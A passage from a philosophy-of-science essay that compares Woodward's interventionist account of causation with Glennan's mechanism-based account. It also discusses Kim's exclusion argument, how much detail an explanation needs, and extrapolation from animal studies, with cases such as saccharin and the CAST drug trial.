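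Glennan seems to have just this kind of mechanism in mind, one that explains why a drug works. But Woodward points out that each step in the explanation is itself a claim about what depends on what. Pain depends on prostaglandins, prostaglandins depend on the enzymes, and the enzymes' activity depends on aspirin. Researchers could in principle test each step with an intervention, just as they tested aspirin itself. On this view, much of what we learn about a mechanism is "more of the same" in finer detail. Glennan's contrast between experiments and mechanisms would then be one of degree, which is probably the most serious objection to his argument.

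### A block on a slope

Woodward (2002), in *What Is a Mechanism?*, proposes four conditions that a model has to meet to describe a mechanism acceptably:

1. The model describes an organised set of parts.
2. The behaviour of each part follows a generalisation that is invariant under interventions.
3. It is possible, at least in principle, to change the generalisation for one part without changing the others.
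4. The model shows how the output would vary if someone changed a part or the input to it.

Woodward calls the third condition *modularity*. Nothing in the list mentions production or a process that connects cause and effect.

Woodward's example is a block sliding down a slope. Gravity pulls the block along the slope with a force of *mg* sin *φ*, where *m* is the block's mass, *g* is the strength of gravity and *φ* is the angle of the slope. Friction resists with a force of *μmg* cos *φ*, where *μ* depends on the two surfaces. Subtracting friction from the pull of gravity and dividing by the mass gives the acceleration:

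*a = g sin φ − μg cos φ*

The "parts" here are two forces, not two pieces of material, and we can change each without changing the rule for the other. Greasing the slope lowers *μ* but does not affect gravity. In weaker gravity the block would press on the slope with less force, but friction would still be the same fraction of that force. On a 30° slope with a *μ* of 0.2, for example, the block accelerates at 3.2 metres per second squared. Grease that lowers *μ* to 0.05 raises the acceleration to 4.5, while moving the ungreased slope to the Moon lowers it to about 0.5.

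The rule for friction is only approximate and fails if the block presses hard enough, but it holds over a wide enough range to meet the second condition. We could describe a lock in the same way, with one rule for each pin.

### A switch in a bacterium

François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how the bacterium *E. coli* makes enzymes for digesting the sugar lactose when lactose is present. A regulatory gene produces a protein called the repressor, which binds to the DNA near the enzyme genes and stops the cell from reading them. When lactose is present, the cell converts some of it into allolactose, which disables the repressor. Lactose therefore turns on the enzyme genes by removing what blocks them.

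Lactose could instead have switched on the enzyme genes directly. In a normal cell, both mechanisms would give the same results.

| Experiment | If lactose disables a repressor | If lactose acts directly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal cell with lactose | Enzymes | Enzymes |
| Normal cell without lactose | No enzymes | No enzymes |
| Regulatory gene disabled, no lactose | Enzymes | No enzymes |

Cells with a disabled regulatory gene make the enzymes even without lactose, which supports the repressor model. Researchers also took cells in which the regulatory gene and the gene for one enzyme were both faulty, and added DNA with working copies of both. The cells made the enzyme for a while and then stopped, presumably because they had built up enough repressor. Woodward thinks that correctly predicting experiments like these is an important part of what it means for the repressor model to be correct.

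Modularity may be too strict a condition. In *Modularity*, Cartwright (2001) denies that all causal systems are modular in a related sense, in which each effect has a cause that affects nothing else in the system. The minimal definition of a mechanism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also leaves modularity out, so it covers mechanisms whose parts are only partly separable. Woodward thinks psychologists rarely show that the boxes in their diagrams of the mind meet the condition, and takes this as a reason to doubt the diagrams, though it could equally be a reason to doubt the condition. But the objection to Glennan does not need modularity, because a system could consist of dependences even if researchers could not change them one at a time.

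### What makes a dependence hold?

Glennan (2010) replies in *Mechanisms* that mechanisms make claims about dependence true. In his example, someone flips a switch and then a light comes on. We may have learned from other flips that the switch controls the light, but those flips do not make it true that this one turned on the light. That depends on what would have happened this time without the flip. Woodward explains how to test such claims, but Glennan thinks we also need to know which facts make them true.

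The philosopher Stathis Psillos suggested that laws of nature determine whether, for example, flipping a switch turned on a light. On the theory he favours, the laws are the generalisations that describe everything that ever happens with the best combination of simplicity and strength. Glennan objects that whether a particular flip turned on the light would then depend on events all over the universe, when it should depend only on local facts. Glennan proposes that it depends instead on the mechanism between the switch and the light.

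This seems right. If an electrician disconnects a wire, the switch no longer affects the bulb, even if nothing else changes. The wiring also explains the conditions under which the bulb depends on the switch, since the switch will work in any conditions that leave the circuit intact. But the wiring explains these facts only because current flows when the switch closes and the bulb glows when current flows, and these are dependences too. Glennan has explained one dependence by describing others and how they are arranged, but he has not shown that a mechanism contains anything more. In a note he says that his view is "not really at odds with Woodward's", because Woodward's diagrams of causal paths are naturally read as diagrams of mechanisms.

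The reply also depends on a broad notion of mechanism. When a batter hits a baseball through a window, no stable system for breaking windows connects the pitch to the broken glass. Glennan concedes that his original 1996 theory did not cover such cases. He suggests treating the bat, ball and window as a short-lived mechanism whose parts behave reliably even though their arrangement will not recur.

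### Activities without alternatives

Peter Machamer and Jim Bogen reject the idea that causation depends on what would have happened otherwise. *Causally productive activities* (Bogen 2008) follows the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that we understand causation by understanding particular activities such as pushing, scraping and burning. On this view, if the wind blew a tent down, it caused the tent to collapse. We do not need to add anything about what happens to other tents, or what would have happened to this one on a calm day.

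Bogen applies this to John Jones, the man who took his wife's birth control pills. In women, the chemicals in the pills, among other things, stop the ovaries from releasing eggs and thicken the mucus in the cervix so that sperm cannot get through. Jones has no ovaries or cervix, so the chemicals cannot do any of this in his body. Bogen thinks this explains why the pills are irrelevant, and that we don't need to ask what would have happened if Jones had not taken them.

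That works for Jones, but suppose a woman whose ovaries never release eggs takes the same pills. They thicken the mucus in her cervix and keep sperm out, which is one of the ways they normally prevent pregnancy, but she would not have become pregnant even without the pills. To see that the chemicals made no difference to whether she became pregnant, we have to consider what would have happened without them, which a list of what they did in her body does not tell us. The chalked cue raised the same problem for Salmon's theory.

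*E. coli* presents the opposite difficulty, because allolactose makes a difference to enzyme production without obviously transferring energy to it. Each step may involve an activity, such as binding, but Woodward argues that the overall relation fits none of the basic kinds of activity that Machamer and colleagues list. He also argues that a chain of productive steps does not always make the first step a cause of the last.

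Glennan adds that saying causes "produce" their effects only offers a synonym for "cause". Bogen accepts that no informative general test separates productive activities from everything else, but he thinks we do not need one, because scientists can find out case by case what produces what.

The activities view is more plausible as an account of production, since one event can produce another without making a difference to whether it happens, as in the firing squad example. People also seem to judge production and dependence separately. In a 1992 experiment by Schlottmann and Shanks, people watched one object appear to hit another. Whether the collision looked like the cause depended on how soon the second object moved, not on whether it was just as likely to move without a collision. That likelihood mattered much more when people judged whether the collision was necessary. This is evidence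 about how people think rather than about causation itself, but it fits the view that production and dependence are two different relations. Glennan's argument, however, needs an explanation of the relevance of properties, and the experiment does not help to provide one.

### Why a longer list is not enough

A better reply is that mechanisms do consist of dependences, but we also need to know how the dependences are connected. Suppose that someone who knows nothing about forces slides blocks down many slopes and records how fast they accelerate. They would find that a block's mass makes no difference. With enough results, they could arrive at the formula for acceleration, which does not include mass.

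Woodward considers adding a rope that runs from the block over a pulley to a second weight. The formula no longer applies, but the rules for gravity and friction still do, so someone who knows them can add the pull of the rope. If the block has a mass of 2 kilograms, the hanging weight is half a kilogram and the pulley turns freely, the block on the ungreased slope accelerates at 0.6 metres per second squared instead of 3.2. A 4-kilogram block would accelerate at 1.8, so the block's mass now matters. Someone who knew only the earlier results would have no reason to expect this, because mass made no difference in any of them.

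This reply still counts against the idea that describing a mechanism is just adding entries to a list. It is not an objection to Woodward, because his fourth condition already requires a model to show how the parts combine.

Even a rough idea of the connections can support new inferences. Before researchers understood the molecular details, they supposed that smoking causes lung cancer by depositing harmful substances in the lungs. If so, people who smoke more or inhale more deeply should get more cancer, and effective filters should reduce the risk. Woodward notes that finding these patterns made it much less likely that a hidden factor explained the link between smoking and cancer, since that factor would have had to produce all the patterns.

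Woodward also thinks that many mechanistic explanations combine dependences with information about space and time. If a chemical reaction goes through an intermediate product, biochemists expect to find that product in the right place between the start and the end of the reaction. Nerve signals are fairly slow, so the speed at which an animal can tell two things apart limits which neural mechanisms it could be using. A list of dependences alone would not support either inference.

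### What happens at the bottom?

Glennan defines mechanisms by the interactions of their parts. Interaction is a causal notion, so using mechanisms to explain what causation is looks circular. Glennan replies that the interactions usually have mechanisms of their own. For example, one neuron excites another through the mechanism at the synapse, and the parts of that mechanism, such as the channels in the membrane, work through smaller mechanisms.

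This avoids explaining any causal relation in terms of itself, but the series must either go on forever or stop. Glennan assumes it stops at fundamental physics. He imagines two particles that attract each other as Newton's theory describes, with nothing between them to transmit the pull. Each makes the other accelerate, and no mechanism explains how. Newton thought something must transmit gravity, but Woodward notes that later physicists failed to find it and grew used to doing without it.

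Woodward's account seems to have an advantage here because it still applies to the particles. Moving one would change the acceleration of the other. A critic can therefore say that Glennan needs interventions to make sense of causation at the fundamental level, and that Woodward does not need mechanisms to do so.

Glennan answers that Woodward's account does not reduce causation to anything simpler either. We also need to know about mechanisms, namely how the equipment works, to be confident that an experimenter moved one particle and changed nothing else. This is a fair point about evidence, but a theory on which all causation consists in being connected by a mechanism still fails if the particles affect each other without one.

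The regress does less damage to Glennan's account of relevance. A light depends on its switch because of the wiring, and this remains a good explanation even if nothing further explains why electric charges attract and repel. The regress limits the theory to dependences outside fundamental physics, but those include all the cases from biology and medicine that Glennan set out to explain.

### Quarters of a neuron

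In *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, Franklin-Hall (2016) objects instead that mechanists have not said which causes, parts and level of detail a good explanation should cite. Her example is how a neuron releases transmitter molecules at one end after receiving them at the other. In the textbook explanation, the incoming molecules open membrane channels that let sodium in. The resulting change in voltage spreads along the cell until calcium enters at the far end and triggers the release.

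Franklin-Hall describes three alternatives. Each gives a true description of organised parts that change in regular ways, but each seems to be a bad explanation:

- **Wrong causes:** The membrane vibrates slightly whenever transmitter molecules arrive. The vibration has no effect on the release, but the model cites it as a step on the way there.
- **Wrong parts:** The model divides the neuron into four quarters, and a change in each quarter changes the next.
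- **Wrong level:** The model describes every atom.

Mechanists can exclude the vibration by adopting Woodward's account, since preventing the vibration would not affect the release. Franklin-Hall thinks this is reasonable, but points out that the solution then comes from Woodward and not from the theory of mechanisms. The activities view cannot exclude the vibration in a principled way, because it has no general test for what counts as a productive activity.

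The quarters are harder to exclude. Craver requires that scientists can detect a part in several independent ways, that they can manipulate it to affect other things, that it exists under normal conditions, and that its properties are stable. A quarter of a neuron meets the first three requirements, and the fourth does little to exclude it. The quarters pass if any degree of stability is enough. Requiring parts to be as stable as possible would exclude everything except the basic constituents of physics, including proteins, which lose their shape when the acidity changes too much. Franklin-Hall also considers requiring a part to be as stable as the behaviour it helps to explain, but each quarter can pass on a signal as long as the neuron can. The quarters also pass Craver's test of mutual manipulability.

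Woodward's conditions do not seem to exclude the quarters either, since cooling one quarter could slow its response without changing how the others respond. But the quarter model is less informative than the textbook model. Some toxins block sodium channels all along a neuron. The textbook model implies that such a toxin would stop the signal, but we cannot infer the toxin's effect from the quarter model because it does not include channels. We could therefore prefer the parts that let us predict the effects of more of the changes we care about.

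This lets us compare models, but it is not the general standard that Franklin-Hall asks for. It depends partly on our interests, and it does not settle how much detail an explanation needs, since a model of every atom would in principle cover even more changes. Her criticism about parts and levels therefore still holds. But it concerns which explanation we should give, and it does not make causal relevance depend on us, since blocking a neuron's sodium channels stops the signal however we divide up the neuron.

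### What the dispute leaves standing

Woodward and Glennan disagree about what causal relevance is. For Woodward, a neuron's sodium channels are relevant because intervening on them would change whether the neuron releases its transmitter. Glennan agrees that it would, but holds that the neuron's mechanism makes this true. Their disagreement doesn't affect which experiments would succeed.

It would also make no difference to what a biologist gains by learning about the repressor in *E. coli*. Someone who knew only that cells make the enzymes when lactose is present could not say what would happen if the regulatory gene stopped working. Repeating the experiment with and without lactose would not help, because both possible mechanisms give the same results in normal cells. The missing knowledge may well consist of further dependences, as Woodward holds, but these are between parts inside the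 cell, and researchers had to change something other than the lactose to discover them.

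## Can a property of the whole matter when the parts do the work?

A key's shape is a property of the whole key. But the key is made of atoms, and those atoms push on the atoms of the lock's pins. If a physicist could trace every push, the atoms would seem to have opened the lock by themselves, with no contribution from the shape. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim turned this worry into a general argument about *higher-level properties*, which are properties of a whole that different arrangements of parts can share. Kim was mainly concerned with the mind, but the argument seems to apply equally to shapes, temperatures and genes.

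### The exclusion argument

Suppose somebody sees a tiger and becomes afraid. We would normally say that seeing the tiger caused the fear. Kim's argument against this has five premises:

1. Each experience has a physical base, a state of the brain that is enough for the person to have that experience.
2. The base of seeing the tiger is enough to cause the base of the fear.
3. Seeing the tiger is not the same property as its base.
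4. An event has only one sufficient cause, unless several causes overdetermine it, as when two soldiers each fire a fatal shot.
5. The fear is not overdetermined.

If all five are true, one brain state causes another, and the second is enough for the fear, so seeing the tiger does not help cause it. Philosophers call such a property *epiphenomenal*, meaning it accompanies a cause without being one.

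Baumgartner supports premise 5 by noting that overdetermining causes normally act along independent paths, like the bullets of two soldiers. Seeing the tiger and its base are not independent in this way. Premise 4 is easier to doubt. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* objects that Kim never gives a precise analysis of overdetermination, or of the "complete, independent cause" it involves. If only independent causes exclude each other, the lack of independence that supports premise 5 also weakens premise 4. For example, a key's shape and its atoms are not independent, so they might not exclude each other.

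The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* describes some replies to the problem that change the account of events and properties, and others that change the account of causation. Glennan takes the second approach. Kim himself responds by giving up premise 3.

### Kim's reduction and the three-inch cube

If seeing the tiger is identical to a certain brain state, there is only one cause and nothing to exclude. To show that a higher-level property is identical to a physical one, Kim first defines it by what it does, then looks for the physical property that does this. For example, a gene is whatever passes characteristics from parents to offspring. Biologists found that DNA does this, and Kim concludes that to be a gene is to have the relevant properties of DNA.

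Kim holds that the basic laws of nature determine which physical property fills a given causal role. Glennan objects that under the same laws, RNA carries genetic information in some viruses, and that life elsewhere might use other molecules. What can serve as a gene also depends on how the parts of an organism are organised.

The reduction may also take away the causal powers it was meant to save. Seconal and Valium both put people to sleep. Kim thinks their chemical properties do this, and that "able to put people to sleep" is only a label for a class of chemical structures. But he also defines temperature by what it does, so temperature would be only a label too. Glennan argues that the problem extends to the most basic properties, because we may be able to describe even mass only by what massive objects do.

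Kim can answer that some properties of wholes concern what a thing consists of rather than what it does. A radio that weighs a kilogram can stretch a spring further than any of its parts can. Kim accepts that wholes have new powers of this kind, and attributes them to *micro-based properties*. An object has such a property if it consists of separate parts *a*₁ to *aₙ* for which

*P₁(a₁), P₂(a₂), …, Pₙ(aₙ) and R(a₁, a₂, …, aₙ).*

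Each *P* describes one part, and *R* describes how the parts relate. For the property of being a water molecule, for example, the parts are two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom, and the relation is the bonds between them.

This is closer to a mechanism, but Glennan points out that structure alone does not explain behaviour. To explain why water dissolves salt, we have to describe how water molecules interact with the salt and break its bonds. Different structures can also share a higher-level property, which is a more serious problem for Kim.

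Glennan imagines building three-inch cubes from wooden blocks that measure 3 × 1 × 1 inches. Each cube has three layers of three blocks. Apart from rotations, there are three ways to build one:

- All nine blocks point the same way.
- The middle layer lies crosswise to the other two.
- The top layer lies crosswise to the other two.

Each arrangement is a different micro-based property, because the blocks stand in different relations. But all three objects are three-inch cubes and fit through the same square hole. Being a three-inch cube is therefore not identical to any one of the arrangements. Kim could try to identify it with having one arrangement or another, but he denies that such "either this or that" properties have causal powers.

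Kim could reply that each cube gets its powers from its own arrangement, and that this is enough to explain why that cube went through the hole. This seems right for any single cube. But it gives us three explanations without identifying the property the cubes share, which someone choosing the size of the hole needs to know.

Another option is to define shape by what it does, for example by saying that two keys have the same shape if they fit the same locks. Glennan calls this "a desperate measure" because it loses the distinction between structure and function. A copy of a key opens a lock because it has the same shape as the original. A master key also opens that lock, but has a different shape.

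Glennan's own definition of relevance also has trouble with this distinction. By his definition, a key's ability to open a lock is relevant to the lock's opening, because without that ability the lock would have stayed shut. It would help to require, as *Explanatory autonomy* (Woodward 2018) does, that causes and effects be distinct, so that every combination of their values is logically possible. If "able to open this lock" means that the lock opens when someone turns the key, it is logically impossible to turn such a key and have the lock stay shut. The condition therefore rules out the ability as a cause of the opening but allows the key's shape.

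### Objects produce effects and properties do not

Glennan's solution relies on the difference between production and relevance. Objects and the events they take part in produce things, but properties do not. When turning a key opens a lock, the turning produces the opening. The key's shape and its microscopic structure are both properties of the same key, so we should not ask which of them produced the opening.

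Which properties are relevant is a separate question, and the answer depends on how the lock works. Because brass and steel keys with the same cuts both open it, the shape is relevant and much of the microscopic structure is not. On this view, Kim's fourth premise might limit how many events can produce an effect, but not how many properties can be relevant to it.

### Which receptors fire when we get cold?

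Glennan applies the distinction to the control of body temperature. When the air gets colder, receptor cells send signals to the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. If the signals together reach a threshold, the hypothalamus triggers responses such as narrowing the blood vessels. Glennan argues that the response depends on the overall volume of signals, regardless of which receptors send them.

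Suppose there are only ten receptors, each either firing or silent, and the body responds when at least six fire. There are 210 ways for exactly six of the ten to fire, and all of them trigger the response. If receptors 1 to 6 are firing and receptor 7 takes the place of receptor 6, the response continues. But if receptor 6 falls silent and no other replaces it, the total drops to five and the response stops. So receptor 6's firing was relevant. Glennan's claim is correct only if we hold the total fixed while changing which receptors fire.

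The total matters because of how the hypothalamus combines the signals. If it responded only when neighbouring receptors fired together, the pattern would matter as well. If it gave more weight to signals from the face, the relevant property would be a weighted total.

Glennan follows Craver and Bechtel in denying that the cold acts on the body as a whole and that the body then acts on its parts. A fall in the temperature of the surroundings consists of many local falls, and each one affects the receptors near it through ordinary causation. The size of the overall fall is still relevant to whether the body responds.

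### Dark and light water bugs

A property of a group can be relevant even when the group does not act as a unit. Glennan discusses a species of water bug, *Sigara distincta*, that comes in several colours. Fish eat the bugs, and a bug is safer when its colour is rare. The proposed explanation is that fish learn to look for the most common colour.

In Glennan's simplified illustration, most of the bugs are dark and the rest are light. A fish eats one in three of the dark bugs it meets, but one in six of the light ones. Suppose a pond has 90 dark bugs and 10 light ones, and each bug meets a fish three times unless it is eaten sooner. A dark bug's chance of surviving is (2/3)³, or 30%, and a light bug's is (5/6)³, or 58%. On average, about 27 dark bugs and 6 light ones survive, so the light share rises from 10% to about 18%. If light bugs became the majority, fish would start to look for them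 and their advantage would disappear.

Glennan argues that individual fish and bugs produce the change in the share of dark bugs, by eating and being eaten. In his view, this population is not an object that could produce the change, because its members live and die separately. Some populations do act as units, for example when they migrate. But even in this population the share of each colour is relevant, since a dark bug would be safer in a pond where dark bugs were rare.

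The philosopher Denis Walsh compares natural selection to the motion of a shadow, which is only a consequence of something else. Glennan replies that a population is made up of its members, not a by-product of them. Moving a barometer's needle does not affect the weather, because the needle's position is only an effect of the weather. But adding enough light bugs to the pond changes what the fish look for, and therefore which bugs they eat.

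The share of bugs of each colour matters because of how the fish hunt. A bug's chance of survival depends on the colours of the other bugs the fish have come across, even if it has never met them. If the fish hunted by smell, the share of each colour would not matter in this way.

### Program explanation and conditional irrelevance

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit made a similar proposal in 1990. Suppose a sealed glass flask of very hot water cracks because certain molecules hit the glass hard enough to break its bonds. On their view, the properties of those molecules produced the crack. But the water's temperature "programmed for" the crack, because it ensured that some molecules or others would hit hard enough. Similarly, a computer's program can ensure a result even though electronic states produce it. We learn from the temperature, but not from a list of the actual collisions, that the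 flask would have cracked even if those particular molecules had missed.

Jackson and Pettit therefore agree with Glennan that higher-level properties can be relevant, but they also hold that lower-level properties are *efficacious*, meaning roughly that they produce the effect. Glennan thinks this is a mistake because no property produces anything. The claim also makes their view more vulnerable to Kim's argument that program explanations give higher-level properties only an informational role, while the physical bases of those properties do the real causing.

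Woodward's notion of *conditional irrelevance* does not require any properties to be efficacious. Let *X* be a higher-level variable, *Y* a set of lower-level variables and *E* the outcome. *Y* is irrelevant to *E*, conditional on *X*, if:

- some interventions on *X* change *E*;
- some interventions on *Y* change *E*; and
- no intervention on *Y* changes *E* as long as *X* keeps the same value.

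In the example with ten receptors, *X* is the number that fire, *Y* is which ones fire, and *E* is whether the body responds. Silencing receptor 6 can change the response, but only by changing how many fire.

Conditional irrelevance requires every pattern of receptor firing with the same total to have the same effect. Woodward stresses that this is a much stronger condition than the one the cube meets, which is that different arrangements can share a higher-level property. Suppose the body responded only if at least six receptors fired and one of them was on the face. Many different patterns would still add up to six, but the total alone would not determine the response.

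Few real cases are this tidy. The pressure of a gas depends on its temperature and volume, and nearly every arrangement of molecules that fits those values produces the same pressure, but a few do not. Woodward allows for cases like this, where the molecular details are nearly irrelevant once temperature and volume are fixed. He claims only that the higher-level explanation is no worse than one that mentions every molecule.

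### What could Kim reply?

Kim could reject Glennan's account of events. On Kim's theory, an event is an object's having a property at a time. A key's having a certain shape and its having a certain microscopic structure would then be two events, and we could again ask which of them produced the opening. Glennan assumes that events are less finely divided, so that Bob's cough and its being loud are not two events. His answer to Kim depends on this assumption, which he does not defend at length.

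Kim could also question how we know that a higher-level property makes a difference. Any experiment on a key's shape also changes its atoms, so it is fat-handed, like touching the Mimosa. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, replies that the base is not a confounder, unlike air pressure in the barometer example. This is reasonable, since requiring the base to stay unchanged would rule out every higher-level cause before anyone did an experiment.

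The reply still does not show that the shape does anything beyond what the atoms do. Kim could accept all the facts about relevance and say that they only describe patterns in what physical bases cause. But relevance seems to be enough to explain how mechanisms work. Even if the total number of signals exerts no force on anything, someone who wants to know whether the body will respond has to know whether the total has reached the threshold.

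### How much detail does an explanation need?

If it makes no difference to the body's response which receptors fire once the total is fixed, an explanation of that response can leave out which ones fire. It is harder to say how much else the explanation can leave out.

In 2011 David Kaplan and Craver proposed a minimum standard for explanatory models in neuroscience, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes. A model has to map onto the mechanism in two ways:

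- The variables in the model correspond to parts, activities, properties or organisational features of the mechanism.
- The dependencies between the variables correspond to causal relations between the parts.

The standard excludes models that only relate inputs to outputs. For example, a formula might predict exactly how much a person's blood vessels will narrow at a given air temperature. If it included nothing about receptors or the hypothalamus, it would describe the response but not explain how the body produces it.

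Arnon Levy and William Bechtel, among others, thought mechanists believed that adding detail always improves an explanation. Craver and Kaplan denied this in 2020, saying that the standard requires some details rather than as many as possible, and that even a complete description would contain only what is relevant to the phenomenon. This is a convincing reading of the standard, but if completeness is the ideal, adding any relevant detail still brings a model closer to it. The encyclopedia's entry, which Craver co-wrote, concedes that this ideal could encourage researchers to keep collecting data about microscopic details that are often irrelevant.

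Levy and Bechtel argue that an abstract description of organisation can explain a system's behaviour without further detail. Biologists often draw networks as points and arrows and leave out what the parts consist of. Suppose A switches on B slowly, and C switches on only while both A and B are on. A brief pulse from A ends before B switches on, so C stays off, while a long pulse switches C on. This follows from the arrows and the delay, whether A, B and C are genes, neurons or electrical relays. Describing the chemistry of a particular gene would not better explain why C stays off during a brief pulse, and would make it harder to see why relays behave the same way.

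A diagram can be equally sparse because nobody knows what belongs in the gaps. Lindley Darden, another of the new mechanists, calls such a diagram a *sketch*, and one that omits known details a *schema*. "DNA → RNA → protein" is a schema, because biologists can fill in the sequences for a particular protein. An arrow in a sketch may stand for an unknown process, so we cannot always tell a sketch from a schema without knowing what researchers know about the mechanism.

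Franklin-Hall raises a different problem for Woodward, who judges explanations by how many questions they answer about what would have happened if things had been different. She argues that this standard makes higher-level explanations "uniformly impoverished", because a description of every particle would answer more of these questions. Woodward replies that if a gas's pressure hardly ever depends on the details of its molecules once its temperature and volume are fixed, those details add almost nothing to an explanation of the pressure. He also counts only the answers an explanation actually gives, and nobody can explain the stock market's movements from fundamental physics, even if they follow from it in principle.

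Whether we can ignore the details depends partly on what nature is like. Woodward cites the physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff, who describe a simple computer model that reproduces realistic fluid flow without most of the microscopic detail. They point out that if such details always mattered, engineers would have to model quarks to model a bulldozer. *Autonomy generalised* emphasises that in other cases some of the details matter. Woodward thinks that facts about neurons probably affect much of human behaviour even once we know the psychological facts, so the best explanations would include both kinds of fact.

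Whether a detail matters also depends on the question. Which receptors fire may not affect whether the blood vessels narrow, but it could affect where a person feels cold. Ten receptors can fire in 1,024 patterns, and someone who did not know how the hypothalamus combines their signals would have to treat each pattern as potentially different. If they learned that it adds the signals up, they would need only the total. They would also know when to stop relying on the total, for instance if an injury cut off the signals from one arm. Knowing a mechanism therefore includes knowing which details we can ignore. Leaving out a detail makes a claim about the mechanism, which researchers can test here by changing which receptors fire while keeping the total the same. Researchers who study neural networks use a similar test, called causal abstraction, to check simplified descriptions of what a network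 computes.

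## When does knowing the mechanism help to predict new cases?

The drug benoxaprofen worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, but killed a significant number of elderly patients once doctors began to prescribe it widely. Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, argue that doctors should have suspected the danger, because the liver breaks down benoxaprofen and the livers of frail old people work less well.

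The problem philosophers call *extrapolation* is how to tell whether a result that holds in the group researchers tested also holds in another group. It affects most medical research, because trials sometimes exclude up to 90% of the patients who could have taken part. It is worse when the research was on animals, since species can differ as much as guinea pigs and rats do in their susceptibility to scurvy. If we know the mechanism behind a result, we can ask whether the other group has the same mechanism, but it is not obvious how to find out.

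### Steel's circle

In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher Daniel Steel describes what he calls the *extrapolator's circle*. To extrapolate a substance's effects from rats to humans, we have to know that the two species are alike in the ways that affect the outcome. But establishing this seems to require already knowing what the substance does to humans, which would make the rat study unnecessary. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, thinks that many difficulties in research on language models have a similar form.

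Steel's solution, *comparative process tracing*, has two steps:

1. Work out the mechanism in the animal, stage by stage.
2. Compare the animal with humans at the stages where they are most likely to differ significantly.

Researchers can skip many of the stages when they compare mechanisms. An early difference matters only if it leads to a later one, so if every route to the outcome passes through one late stage, comparing that stage can be enough.

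Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes cancer much more readily in rats than in mice. Researchers wanted to know which animal better predicted aflatoxin's effect in humans. All three species convert aflatoxin into the same product, but mice then detoxify this product very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the product binds to DNA in liver cells, and these cells have unusually many mutations of one kind. Human cells in the laboratory developed the same kind of mutation. Steel concludes that the rat is the better model.

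Howick and colleagues object that the comparison relied on studies of human metabolism and human blood samples. They argue that studies of humans make the studies of rats redundant, so Steel is still in the circle. This doesn't seem to follow. Someone can know that humans do not detoxify aflatoxin well without knowing that it gives them cancer. The experiments on rats provide evidence about what happens to an animal that fails to detoxify it.

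Howick and colleagues raise a better objection by asking how researchers could know that every route passes through the stage they compared. A substance might produce the same outcome by a route nobody has noticed.

### Saccharin and rat bladders

Researchers can learn a lot by comparing a single stage of a mechanism, as the case of the sweetener saccharin shows. *Saccharin and its salts* (1999), a review by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, describes an experiment in which researchers fed 50 male and 50 female rats a diet containing 5% sodium saccharin, bred them, and kept the offspring on the same diet for life. Among male offspring that lived at least 67 weeks, 8 of 45 developed bladder cancer, compared with none of 42 on an ordinary diet.

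A larger experiment with the same two-generation design varied the dose. The table shows the results for male offspring that were alive at 15 months.

| Sodium saccharin in the diet | Male rats | Rats with bladder carcinoma |
|---|---|---|
| None | 324 | 0 |
| 1% | 658 | 1 (0.2%) |
| 3% | 472 | 4 (0.8%) |
| 4% | 189 | 8 (4.2%) |
| 5% | 120 | 11 (9.2%) |
| 6.25% | 120 | 8 (6.7%) |
| 7.5% | 118 | 19 (16%) |

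These doses are far higher than the amounts people eat. Someone who ate a kilogram of food a day would need 50 grams of sodium saccharin to match the 5% diet. At the average intake that IARC reports, a person weighing 70 kilograms would eat less than 0.07 grams a day.

By 1999, researchers had worked out the main stages by which the tumours develop:

1. Saccharin passes through the body unchanged and enters the urine.
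2. At high doses of sodium saccharin, solid particles containing calcium phosphate form in the urine.
3. The particles damage the cells that line the bladder.
4. The lining grows new cells to repair the damage, and this extra cell division can lead to tumours.

The particles form only in urine that is concentrated, not too acidic, and rich in calcium phosphate and protein. According to IARC, this combination appears to be unique to the rat. Doses that made bladder cells multiply in rats did not do so in mice, hamsters or guinea pigs.

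Knowing the mechanism also clarified which property of the diet mattered. Rats fed the acid form of saccharin have about as much saccharin in their urine as rats fed the sodium form, but their bladders are not damaged. Saccharin in the urine is therefore not enough to cause harm, even in rats. High doses of various other sodium salts also produce the particles.

IARC concluded that the mechanism "is not relevant to humans". The US National Toxicology Program had put saccharin on its list of carcinogens in 1981. Salon's *Feds drop saccharin from the list of cancer-causing chemicals* (2000) reports that the program removed it because rat and human urine are so different.

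Direct evidence about humans and other primates would not have settled the question. An early Canadian study found that men who used artificial sweeteners had about 1.6 times the usual risk of bladder cancer. But it found no such link in women, and later studies of the general population did not confirm the result. Researchers gave 20 monkeys sodium saccharin for up to 23 years and found no bladder tumours, but IARC considered the dose low and the number of animals small.

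Saccharin is a good example of Steel's method. If the particles do not form, the later stages do not follow, so researchers could compare the composition of rat and human urine without tracing every stage in humans. But this only shows that humans are unlikely to get tumours in the way rats do, and saccharin could still cause cancer by another route. Sodium saccharin does not bind to the DNA in rats' bladders or livers, which is evidence against the most obvious alternative. A few tests in mice did find genetic damage, though impurities might explain it. IARC classed saccharin as "not classifiable", which is weaker than calling it harmless.

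### Fewer extra beats, more deaths

After a heart attack, some people have extra beats that begin in the lower chambers of the heart. Echt, Liebson and colleagues note in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that these patients have a higher risk of dying suddenly, and that doctors often gave them drugs to suppress the beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this treatment saves lives.

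Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes the design. In June 1987, 27 hospitals and clinics began enrolling patients. The researchers tried the drugs on each patient and kept only the patients whose extra heartbeats were suppressed. They then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a dummy pill, without telling them or their doctors which. In April 1989 they stopped giving two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients were dying. The final results covered an average of ten months.

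| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Dummy pill (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes unrelated to the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

In total, 8.3% of the patients on the drugs died, compared with 3.5% of the others. That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers continued to test a third drug, moricizine, but stopped in August 1991 because of excess deaths.

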